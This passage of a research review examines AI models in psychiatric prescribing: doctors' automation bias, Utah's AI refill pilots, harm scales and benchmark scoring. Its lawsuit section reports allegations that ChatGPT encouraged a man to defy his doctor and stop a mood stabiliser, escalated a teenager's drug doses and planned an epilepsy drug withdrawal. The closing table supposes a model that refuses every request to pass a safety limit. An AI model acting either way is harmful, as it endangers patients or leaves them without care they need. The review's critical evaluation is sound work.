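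The doctors who received faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only correct ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all of this difference came from the three vignettes with faulty advice, scores on those vignettes would have been about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect may have been larger among those who read the errors. The trial compared faulty advice with correct advice and had no group without advice, so part of the difference may reflect how much correct advice helps.

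*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures missing from the PsychBench study. Forty-six dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answers with citations and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

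In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors gave up their right answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one citation supported the model's answer, but in only two of the 25 where they saw no support. These numbers are small, and a doctor already persuaded by the model's answer may have judged the citations more generously.

The same could happen if models looked up guidelines, as the PsychBench team proposes. A model could cite a genuine passage from the wrong guideline, and a doctor who checked only whether the passage supported the recommendation could miss the error.

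Clinicians also follow potentially harmful advice in everyday practice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations at 16 Kenyan clinics. Most of the clinics' staff were clinical officers, who can prescribe but are not physicians. GPT-4o gave potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations, most often by recommending an unsuitable drug (54 consultations). Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of these 115 consultations and partly in 42. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Only about 5% of all the consultations reviewed were for neurological or psychiatric problems, so the study gives little indication of how psychiatrists would respond.

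Rejecting good advice is also a risk. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial, had experts review 1,000 answers in which a model had raised a serious alert. The experts judged about 92% of the answers to be entirely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians ignored 23% of them and followed only 20% in full. The trial found no evidence that the system changed prescribing for the conditions it tracked. A psychiatrist who learns to dismiss a model's warnings might therefore miss a correct one about an antidepressant.

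### Whether experience or warnings help

Senior doctors are probably better at rejecting wrong advice, but they still accept some of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged the readers to trust the system.

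A doctor's general attitude to AI may matter less than expected. In one experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most doctors gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classed as highly sensitive to it. The researchers had expected mainly doctors who trusted AI to do this, but found no such relationship.

Warnings look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each case, based on how three other language models rated the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light would work less well for errors that several models share.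 For example, if all three models also mistook the man's mania for depression, the light for sertraline might be green.

A model can also check a prescription that someone else has written. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested this with six pharmacists and 91 prescribing problems in 40 invented cases. Pharmacists found 61% of the problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's help and 46% without it, although the difference could be due to chance. With the model, they caught 66% of the problems that could cause serious harm, about one and a half times as many as without it. But they found fewer of the unsuitable doses with the model (43%) than without it (52%).

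### Professional opinion

Psychiatrists who write about language models tend to recommend them for supporting tasks but advise against letting them choose the drug. Satodiya (2026), in *Generative AI for the Clinical Psychopharmacologist*, a column in the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, suggests using models to summarise new research, draft patient leaflets, write letters to insurers, help train junior staff, and organise a complicated treatment history into a timeline. He or she says doctors should not delegate final drug decisions, especially in complex or high-risk cases. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, similarly supports using models for documentation or preliminary assessment, but not for unsupervised high-stakes decisions.

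*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports interviews with 42 physicians, half of them in psychiatry. Participants said that AI could support diagnosis and treatment and help reduce errors.

Organising information and choosing a drug are less separate than this advice implies. If a model's timeline leaves out one hypomanic episode, an antidepressant could look safe, even to a doctor who chooses the drug without the model. Satodiya therefore accepts using a model to organise information only if the clinician verifies every key detail, which would take up some of the time the model saves.

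Satodiya also tells doctors to check the most important claims in any answer, including the drug's approved use, dose, contraindications and interactions. In the opening case, sertraline could pass all of these checks as a treatment for depression. To catch the error, the doctor would also have to check the patient's current mood.

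## Prescribing systems in use and reported harm

Utah plans to let an AI renew some antidepressants without a clinician approving each request. Under the state's agreement with Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic, the clinic's AI is not allowed to start a patient on a drug, so it could not prescribe sertraline to the man in the opening case. It could still renew sertraline for someone who has become manic while taking it.

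### The agreement with Legion Health

State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of AI Policy can temporarily suspend some state rules for a company and monitor the results. The Utah Department of Commerce stresses in its summary of the agreement that it is not endorsing the technology. The waiver lasts 12 months and does not remove anyone's liability if a patient is harmed.

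The AI may renew long-term psychiatric drugs such as SSRIs for depression and anxiety. It may not issue a new prescription or change a dose, so it can't switch a patient to a different drug. The agreement excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate, and any drug that needs new blood tests or heart monitoring before renewal, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

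These exclusions cover most drugs that treat mania, so many people with known bipolar disorder will still need a clinician for at least part of their treatment. The state's summary does not say whether the AI could renew sertraline for someone who also takes lithium.

PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that patients must be stable, have a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist, and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's web page *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, patients are told that AI is involved, verify their identity, confirm their prescriptions, and answer short questions about their current state. If the answers raise no concern, the refill goes to the pharmacy.

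The AI must pass the request to a clinician if it detects suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania, or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. TechRepublic reports that the agreement also covers signs of hypomania, which are easier to miss than signs of mania. Psychosis is not on the state's published list. The ban on antipsychotics will exclude most people with a known psychotic illness, but someone who takes only an SSRI can still develop delusions.

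Physician review decreases in stages. The last column of the table follows from the required percentages.

| Requests | Human review | Required agreement with the AI | Most disagreements allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 | A physician checks each one before it goes to the pharmacy | More than 98% | 4 |
| Next 1,000 | Intensive review afterwards | More than 99% | 9 |
| All later requests | Random monthly samples | None given in the summary | None given in the summary |

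Legion must also send the state monthly reports on how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm to patients.

The pilot had apparently not started by early December, although the state's web page describes the service in the present tense. Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, reported on December 2 that Legion planned to launch it by the end of the year. There are no results yet, so the safeguards can be judged only on their design.

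### A patient who becomes hypomanic between renewals

In a second invented case, a 29-year-old woman has taken 100 mg of sertraline a day for 18 months. Her depression lifted long ago, and she sees a psychiatrist twice a year. She has never had a period of elevated mood, so nobody suspects bipolar disorder. Ten days before her tablets run out, she begins sleeping four hours a night and waking full of energy. She talks fast, takes on two extra projects at work and buys a motorbike. She needs a clinician to reassess the sertraline, whether or not it caused these symptoms.

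She meets all the reported eligibility rules because she has a psychiatrist, has not been in hospital and was stable until this month. The drug and dose are correct, so only the questions about how she is doing can reveal the change, not the identity and prescription checks.

The wording of those questions matters a lot, but the state's pages do not give it. If the AI asks how she has been feeling, she will say "great", as would a patient who has recovered. If it asks whether she has trouble sleeping, she can truthfully say no. She would probably say yes if it asked whether she needs much less sleep than usual without feeling tired.

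Even a good question works only if she has noticed the change and is willing to report it, and she may guess that answering yes will delay her refill. A psychiatrist who met her might notice her fast speech, which typed answers would not show. Her partner may have noticed the motorbike, but the published steps do not include asking relatives. Clinicians also renew some prescriptions without seeing the patient, though, and a psychiatrist who did so could easily miss the hypomania too.

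Physician review might not help her much. If hers is one of the first 250 requests, a physician will check it before the pharmacy fills it. But a physician who sees only her written answers will also read "great" and agree with the AI. The state's summary does not specify what the reviewer sees or whether the reviewer contacts the patient. For the next 1,000 requests, the review comes after the renewal, when she may already have the tablets. After that, a physician will look at her case only if it is in the monthly sample.

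If she does report the change, the agreement requires the AI to involve a clinician. This is safer than simply refusing the refill, because suddenly running out of sertraline can cause withdrawal symptoms, and if she turned out to be well, her depression might return needlessly.

### What the agreement rates can show

The AI could agree with physicians on almost every request and still miss every manic or hypomanic patient, because so few requests will come from these patients. If their share of Legion's requests matched the 0.4% rate on the US sertraline label, there would be about one among the first 250 requests and four among the next 1,000. If the reviewing physicians recognised all five, the AI missed all five, and they agreed on everything else, the AI would score 99.6% in both stages and pass.

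The true share could be higher or lower, but the problem remains whenever a dangerous event is rarer than the disagreement the threshold allows. An absence of reported harm would not settle the question either, because even with no serious harm in 1,250 requests, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about one in 400.

Legion could test the AI better with several hundred simulated patients like those of Schmidgall and colleagues. Half would be hypomanic, and some of those would be reluctant to admit it. The results would show how many hypomanic patients the AI sends to a clinician and how many healthy patients it delays.

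### Why renewal differs from choosing a drug

An AI that can only repeat a psychiatrist's choice can't make many of the errors found in tests such as PsychBench. It can't start a manic patient on an antidepressant, add a second antipsychotic, or go back to a drug that failed years ago.

When an AI renews a prescription, the remaining danger is that a suitable drug has become unsuitable. The patient may have become manic or pregnant, or another doctor may have prescribed an interacting drug such as linezolid. The AI has to find out what has changed since the last prescription. Most drug benchmarks, including RxEval, do not measure this ability, so a high score for choosing drugs is weak evidence that a model can renew them safely.

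Renewing a prescription also repeats any mistake made in starting it. If the woman's psychiatrist never asked about past hypomania before starting sertraline, an appointment might prompt someone to ask, but an automated refill would not. The risk from any one refill is probably small, but patients on long-term treatment need many refills.

Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that in October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. The AI chooses from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Success with acne would be weak evidence that an AI could safely start antidepressants, because a poorly chosen cream rarely does serious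 harm and the choice doesn't depend on whether the patient is manic.

### Doctronic

Utah's first renewal programme is broader and has been running since January 2026. An AI from the company Doctronic can renew nearly 200 common drugs, including SSRIs. Each renewal can last 30, 60 or 90 days, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Someone who became manic a week after a 90-day refill could therefore go almost three months before the AI asked further questions.

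ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story from July, describes how Doctronic's chatbot handles refills. The chatbot asks about the patient's prescriptions and medical history, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and then renews the drug or transfers the patient to one of the company's doctors. When the story was published, human doctors were still reviewing every order, but Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

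| | Legion Health | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Long-term psychiatric drugs, with many exclusions | Nearly 200 common drugs, including SSRIs |
| Controlled substances | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Human review | Reduced in stages | Reduced in stages |
| Status | Planned for the end of 2026 | Running since January 2026 |

The state lists signs of mania as a trigger for human review in its account of Legion's safeguards, but does not mention mania in its comparison with Doctronic. Doctronic's chatbot may still ask about it. But good questions are harder to design for nearly 200 drugs than for a few classes of psychiatric drug, and Doctronic may ask a patient on sertraline questions meant mainly to detect physical side effects. Its questions about medical history might be better at revealing a dangerous combination, though.

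The programme could by now have produced useful safety data, but the state's summary does not report how often Doctronic's AI disagreed with doctors, how many requests it passed on, or whether any patient came to harm.

### Access and physicians' objections

Utah argues mainly that patients can't get care. Most of its counties have an official shortage of mental health providers, and up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access. The state also argues that slow refills lead to avoidable deterioration, and that automating refills would free clinicians for more complex patients.

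The argument about refills is reasonable, since a gap in treatment can be dangerous too. But the programme would do less for the 500,000 than readers might assume, because patients must already have a psychiatrist to qualify. People without one would benefit only indirectly, if psychiatrists used the time they saved to take on new patients. Legion's monthly reports to the state, as described in the summary, would not measure whether that happens.

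Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state asking it to halt the Doctronic programme. The Associated Press dates the letter, which came from 11 board members, to March, while Hooper Lundy gives April 20. The members objected to automatic renewal of drugs that can have side effects or interactions. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, says that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news. The five people overseeing it were AI specialists, none of them doctors. The state declined to stop the programme.

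Other critics accept AI prescribing in principle. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts told the Associated Press that these systems should have to meet rigorous standards comparable to those for human doctors, who train and take tests for years before getting a licence.

### Who has to test the systems

In the United States, states license doctors, while the FDA regulates medical technology, including AI that directly affects medical decisions. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which would leave its regulation to the state. Some experts disagree, and the executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

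The testing required depends on each company's agreement with Utah. Legion has to show that physicians agree with its AI, and the published terms do not mention a trial against ordinary care or an independent test with hypomanic patients. Utah may be moving towards outside scrutiny, since the pilots it announced in October have external evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). It is also widening the programme, and the three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

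### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's drug advice

An ordinary chatbot has neither the eligibility rules nor the physician reviews of the Utah programme, and several people have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's advice on drugs. The suit closest to psychiatric prescribing comes from David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington. CBS News reported on it in October 2026 in *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions, and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor.

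*ChatGPT'nin tıbbi tavsiyesi hastanelik etti* (2026), from the Turkish outlet Samanyolu Haber, gives more detail about Rosenthal's case. Rosenthal had a history of attention problems and depression. He began using ChatGPT in June 2025 to write poetry, and says he became dependent on it. According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave him wrong information about drug interactions and supported his decision to stop a mood stabiliser that his doctor had prescribed. His mental health deteriorated, and he spent weeks in hospital that year. His lawyers argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people engaged at the expense of their safety, and that ChatGPT's advice broke California law because it has no medical licence.

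These are allegations in a newly filed suit, and the order of events does not prove that the advice caused the illness. Stopping a mood stabiliser can lead to a relapse, but someone who is becoming manic may also stop treatment because they feel well, and spend long nights talking to a chatbot. Both could be true if a chatbot encouraged someone to stop treatment when the illness had already inclined them to do so. Full, dated transcripts and a record of his symptoms would help to show whether the advice or the mania came first.

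OpenAI's reply to another suit, in which a family blames ChatGPT for a teenager's fatal overdose, gives some idea of how it may defend itself. The complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, alleges that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drugs, but that an updated model later suggested increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations. The case concerns recreational use more than psychiatric treatment. An OpenAI spokesperson called the situation "heartbreaking" and said that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*. The company also pointed out that the version he used is no longer available, which is relevant to the risk today but does not settle whether the old version caused harm.

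In a third suit, the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026, allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medication, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. She reduced her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 mg to zero, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), which notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death. Lamotrigine is also a mood stabiliser, so a person with bipolar disorder could ask a chatbot for the same schedule. Doctors normally reduce the drug gradually, so a chatbot could give a sensible-looking timetable without checking whether the patient should stop at all.

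Courts may take years to resolve these claims. Tech Justice Law, a legal group representing one of the people suing OpenAI, says similar cases became part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco Superior Court in February 2026.

### Why reports of harm cannot give a rate

Lawsuits and medical case reports can reveal a kind of harm that researchers had not thought to test, such as a chatbot supporting a user's decision to stop a mood stabiliser. They can't show how common that harm is, because nobody outside the companies can count how many conversations are about stopping a psychiatric drug. Three harmful conversations could be three out of 3,000 or three out of 30 million.

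The number of harmful conversations is also unknown. A person who becomes manic after bad advice may never link the mania to the advice, or may not tell a doctor about the chatbot. People who sue are likely to have suffered serious harm and kept the transcript. Helpful conversations are even harder to count, because a patient whom a chatbot persuades to keep taking lithium has no reason to report it. A useful comparison would also include what similar patients do without a chatbot, since many people stop psychiatric drugs on their own or on the advice of friends.

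Legion's monthly reports could avoid part of this problem, because they will count all renewals as well as reported harm. If the state published them, researchers could calculate a rate of harm, though it might still be too low. For example, if the woman in the second case went to an emergency department in another city, Legion might not learn of her mania unless she, her family or the hospital reported it to the company.

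## Classifying errors by harm and weighing them against accuracy

Sertraline might have no visible effect on the manic man in the opening case, or it might keep him in hospital for another month. Either way, most tests of language models would count the recommendation as one error. Researchers need a scale of harm to judge how bad the error is, and a rule for combining harm with accuracy to judge how many good recommendations would make up for it.

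### Cause, type and severity

Researchers classify drug errors by cause, type or severity. In the opening case, a plausible cause is that six years of notes on depression influenced the model more than one note on mania. The type of error is recommending a drug that conflicts with the patient's current state. The severity is the harm the drug does or could do.

The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) published a taxonomy in 1999 that records the patient's outcome, the type of error and its causes separately. Some researchers combine two systems to do the same. *Drug-related problems and their predictors in pediatric community-acquired infections*, a study from Pakistan, uses the PCNE scheme for type and cause and the NCC MERP criteria for severity.

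The cause of an error matters most for prevention. *Applicability of drug-related problem (DRP) classification system for classifying severe medication errors* (Linden-Lahti, Takala and colleagues, 2023) describes the cause as essential information about severe errors and finds that no established system is ideal for classifying them.

None of PsychBench's six error categories describes how severe an error is. The categories mix what is wrong with the recommendation, such as "conflict with the current condition," with how the model went wrong, such as "disregard of treatment history."

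### The NCC MERP index

The best-known severity scale for drug errors is the index from NCC MERP (2022), which has nine categories. The table applies them to the opening case.

| Category | Meaning | Example with sertraline |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | The hospital's model tends to suggest antidepressants in mania |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient | A pharmacist cancels the prescription before the first dose |
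| C | Reached the patient without harm | He takes one tablet and nothing happens |
| D | Reached the patient and required monitoring or action to prevent harm | Nurses watch him more closely for several days |
| E | Temporary harm that required treatment | His mania worsens and he needs more medication |
| F | Temporary harm that led to or prolonged a hospital stay | He goes home two weeks later than he would have |
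| G | Permanent harm | He has a disabling accident while manic |
| H | Required action to keep the patient alive | He needs resuscitation after the accident |
| I | Death | He dies in the accident |

Categories E, F, G and I require only that the error "may have contributed to" the outcome. This is useful in psychiatry because mania can worsen without any drug, so nobody could prove that sertraline was responsible. The council's definition of harm also includes damage to emotional or psychological function, so worse mania counts as harm even if the man is physically well.

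NCC MERP (2022) designed the index to help hospitals track errors consistently, and encourages researchers to use it too. *Medication Errors in Psychiatric Hospitals*, a study from Saudi Arabia, applies it to psychiatric care. The index is harder to apply to a language model's suggestions. If the doctor on duty rejects the sertraline suggestion at once, the event could fall under category A or B, depending on whether a bad suggestion counts as an error before anyone prescribes the drug.

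People who use the index to classify errors agree fairly well. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors (2007)*, users of an error-reporting system classified 27 scenarios. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61 with all nine categories and 0.74 after the researchers merged them into six.

### From actual harm to potential harm

The index grades what happened to a patient, but in most tests of language models nobody takes the drug. Researchers therefore have to estimate what could have happened. *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, a study of human prescribers, shows one method. Three senior doctors assumed that each error had reached the child and chose a category from C to I. The researchers accepted a category if at least two doctors chose it.

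*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions? (2026)* instead uses fixed rules with four levels of potential harm. A dose ten times too high is at the highest level, and a dose ten times too low is one level below. Fixed rules are consistent, but clinicians had not reviewed these, and they would not suit every drug. For example, a tenth of the normal lithium dose would leave a manic patient practically untreated.

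Grading errors by harm can change which model looks safest. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* tested four older models on seven cases, and clinicians made 49 assessments of each model's recommendations.

| Model | Median number of errors across all cases | Assessments that found a potentially life-threatening recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29 | 16.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32 | 38.8% |
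| Claude-2 | 34 | 57.1% |
| Llama-2-70b | 48 | 28.6% |

Llama-2-70b made the most errors, but clinicians found life-threatening advice twice as often from Claude-2 as from Llama-2-70b. A hospital choosing between these two models by error count alone would have picked Claude-2, despite its more dangerous advice.

### NOHARM

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed recent harm scale. Its benchmark has 100 cases based on questions that Stanford doctors sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants with changed details that should not affect the advice. The cases cover ten specialties, none of them psychiatry.

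For each case, the researchers listed possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. There were 4,249 in total, and three doctors independently rated each one from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Judgement | Harm if the model gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | The model should recommend it | Severe, moderate or mild harm from leaving it out |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None counted |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The model should not recommend it | Mild, moderate or severe harm from recommending it |

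Recommending something harmful is an error of commission, and leaving out something necessary is an error of omission. A model that recommended only sertraline for the man in the opening case would make both errors, because it would also fail to recommend a drug that treats mania.

Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three doctors rated it so. In their bipolar study, Perlis and colleagues counted a drug as poor if any one of three experts listed it. The first rule may miss dangers that only one specialist noticed, while the second may include drugs that are merely unpopular. Severe error rates from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable.

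NOHARM's main score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. In a hypothetical example, a manic patient needs quetiapine (weight 24), blood tests (8) and advice about sleep (1), and recommending sertraline would be a severe error (24). The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model's answer | Ordinary F1 | Severity-weighted F1 |
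|---|---|---|
| Quetiapine, blood tests, sleep advice and sertraline | 86 | 73 |
| Quetiapine and sleep advice | 80 | 86 |

Weighting puts the safer answer first. But the answer with sertraline still scores 73, which many readers would take for a respectable result.

The weights make a severe error count 24 times as much as a mild one, but they have no clinical basis. Wu and colleagues chose them because nearby values would rank the models in almost the same order.

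One study tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

That last figure partly reflects how answers were scored. The automated grader often marked an action as missing when an answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Wu and colleagues also caution that their rates describe this set of cases and do not predict how often patients are harmed.

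In a randomised part of the study, 101 doctors planned treatment for six cases each. Their plans were better when they had access to GPT-5.4, but they often left out appropriate advice the model had given, so a model's correct recommendation may not reach the patient.

Another problem with using a language model as the grader is that models may disagree about harm. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses (2026)* cites a study by Nasser in which model judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042, where 1 is perfect). NOHARM's grader agreed with doctors about as closely as the doctors agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.8. The likely reason is that doctors had already rated the harm of each action, so the grader only had to decide whether an answer included it.

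### The dual-track benchmark

*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from PsychBench's) introduces the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark, which covers 26 hospital departments, including psychiatry. It scores answers to 2,069 open questions on 30 criteria. Seventeen criteria concern safety and 13 concern effectiveness, such as following guidelines. Each is weighted from 1 to 5 by clinical risk.

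Eight of the safety criteria cover absolute contraindications, and an answer gets 1 if it avoids the forbidden treatment and 0 if it does not. The other nine allow partial credit. For example, if an answer should cover points worth 5, 4 and 3 and covers only the first, it gets 5/12, or 0.42. The total is a weighted average, in which sᵢ is the score on question i and wᵢ is its weight:

Total = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

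Six models averaged 54.7% on safety and 62.3% on effectiveness. Their scores were 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios than in ordinary ones. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.67 on fatal drug interactions and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.64, while three other general models scored 0.25 or less.

MedGPT was the best model by far, scoring 0.91 on safety. It belongs to Medlinker, which employs the study's first author, so an independent team should repeat the comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 0.10 on diagnosing common conditions also looks doubtful. It is so low that a technical fault seems more likely than a lack of medical knowledge.

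The benchmark's formula does not prevent a dangerous model from scoring well, although its safety criteria are called the "Safety Gate". If a model answers 95 of 100 equally weighted questions perfectly and recommends an absolutely contraindicated drug in the other five, it scores 95%.

The team did measure one danger that average scores conceal, which is that the one answer a patient gets may be the model's worst. They had each model answer 60 questions ten times and looked at the worst answer to each question. DeepSeek-R1 scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the worst of up to three answers, but only about 0.4 for the worst of ten.

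### How PsychBench's leaderboard hides a weak result

PsychBench's overall ranking has no safety term. PsychBench rescaled each measure using the lowest and highest results among the 16 models, averaged the measures within each task, and then averaged the five tasks. The table shows results for three models when the prompt didn't include a solved example.

| Model | Medication | Average of the other four tasks | Overall | Rank |
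|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-4-8k | 72.64 | 86.6 | 83.79 | 1 |
| Doubao-pro-32k | 24.11 | 92.2 | 78.61 | 5 |
| Moonshot-v1-32k | 93.31 | 66.9 | 72.15 | 8 |

Doubao-pro-32k ranked fifth overall although it had the lowest medication score of the 16 models. Without the medication task, it would rank first. Moonshot-v1-32k had the best medication score but ranked eighth overall. A hospital choosing a model to help with prescribing would pick Doubao over Moonshot if it looked only at the overall ranking.

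The rescaled scores seem to run from 20 to 100, so Doubao's 24.11 means that it was at or near the bottom on each medication measure, not that it got 24% of its drugs right. Those measures compare its drugs with the discharge prescription and treat harmless and harmful differences alike, so the low score doesn't mean that Doubao was the most dangerous model.

Patients with mania have so little influence on the ranking that a model could recommend an antidepressant to every one of them and hardly change its position. The 22 patients diagnosed with a manic episode are 7.3% of the sample, and medication is one of five tasks, so their drug recommendations make up about 1.5% of the overall score before rescaling.

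### Shares of errors

PsychBench reports that conflicts made up 33% of errors but gives no error rate, so the risk to patients can't be calculated. The risk of a conflict could be 3.3% per recommendation if one recommendation in ten contained a single error, or 19.8% if six in ten did.

A type of error can make up a small share of errors but a large share of harm. Basic mistakes in using a drug were only 4% of the errors in PsychBench. If all of those were severe and all the others mild, that 4% would account for half of the total harm under NOHARM's weights.

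### Three scoring rules

Anyone comparing two models has to weigh accuracy against safety when the more accurate model also makes more dangerous recommendations. Let G be the percentage of cases in which a model ranks the best drug first, and P the percentage in which it recommends at least one poor drug.

| Rule | Formula | What the scorer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Score = G − wP | The weight w, meaning how many best choices one case with a poor choice cancels |
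| Pass-or-fail limit | Reject the model if P > L, then rank the rest by G | The limit L |
| Separate reporting | Publish G and P side by side | Nothing, but the reader has to weigh them |

The bipolar study by Perlis and colleagues is a good test of these rules because GPT-4 Turbo answered the same cases with and without a treatment guideline. With the guideline, G was 50.8 and P was 12.0. Without it, G was 23.4 and P was 10.8. The guideline raised G, the percentage of best choices, by 27.4 points and P, the percentage of cases with a poor choice, by 1.2 points.

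Under a weighted sum, the guideline is worth using if 27.4 is greater than 1.2w, so the break-even weight is 27.4 / 1.2, or about 23.

| Weight w | Score with guideline | Score without guideline | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8 | 12.6 | With guideline |
| 10 | −69.2 | −84.6 | With guideline |
| 24 | −237.2 | −235.8 | Without guideline |

The guideline comes out ahead unless one case with a poor choice outweighs about 23 best choices. That is a large weight, though slightly less than the 24 to 1 that NOHARM uses to weight severe errors against mild ones. Whether it is reasonable depends on what the poor choices were. Lithium for a patient with failing kidneys might deserve such a weight, but a drug that one expert disliked would not. Perlis and colleagues did not separate these two kinds of poor choice.

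The break-even weight is also very uncertain, because the 1.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. If the guideline really raised the rate of poor choices by three points, the break-even weight would fall to about 9. If it didn't raise the rate at all, using the guideline would be better at any weight.

Counting drugs instead of cases reverses the direction of the difference, since the model named 120 poor drugs with the guideline and 140 without it. By this count, the guideline improved accuracy and reduced poor choices, so the model did better with it regardless of how much weight poor choices are given.

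Both counts are valid, but they suit different uses of the list. The number of poor drugs matters if a doctor might pick any of the five, and the number of cases matters more if a single poor drug on the list might mislead the doctor. If the doctor always takes the top suggestion, what matters is how often a poor drug came first, which the paper does not report.

A pass-or-fail limit avoids the need for a weight, but the result can depend on small differences. With a limit of 11% of cases, the model would fail with the guideline and pass without it, even though it chooses the best option more than twice as often with the guideline. With a limit of 15%, it would pass in both conditions, and the model with the guideline would be preferred. One defensible limit is the clinicians' rate of 24.4%, and the model stayed below it with and without the guideline.

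Strict limits also require large tests. If a model makes no dangerous recommendations in 50 independent cases, its true rate of making them could still be nearly 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error. To test how often a model recommends an antidepressant in mania, all 300 patients would have to be manic, and PsychBench has at most 63 manic patients.

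Reporting accuracy and harm separately is the safest choice for published studies, because readers can apply their own weight or limit. Sometimes they need neither, as when the unaided model matched the clinicians on best choices (23.4% and 23.1%) and made poor choices less than half as often, so it did at least as well under any weight. The drawback of separate reporting is that a busy buyer may look only at the more flattering number.

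### The cost of strict limits

A model can meet a limit on dangerous recommendations by recommending nothing. In a hypothetical test, three models each assess 100 manic patients and may recommend an antidepressant to no more than 1% of them.

| Model's behaviour | Antidepressant recommended | No effective drug for mania recommended | Passes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request | 0 | 100 | Yes |
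| Always suggests only a mild sedative | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| Suggests quetiapine for 98 patients and sertraline for two | 2 | 2 | No |

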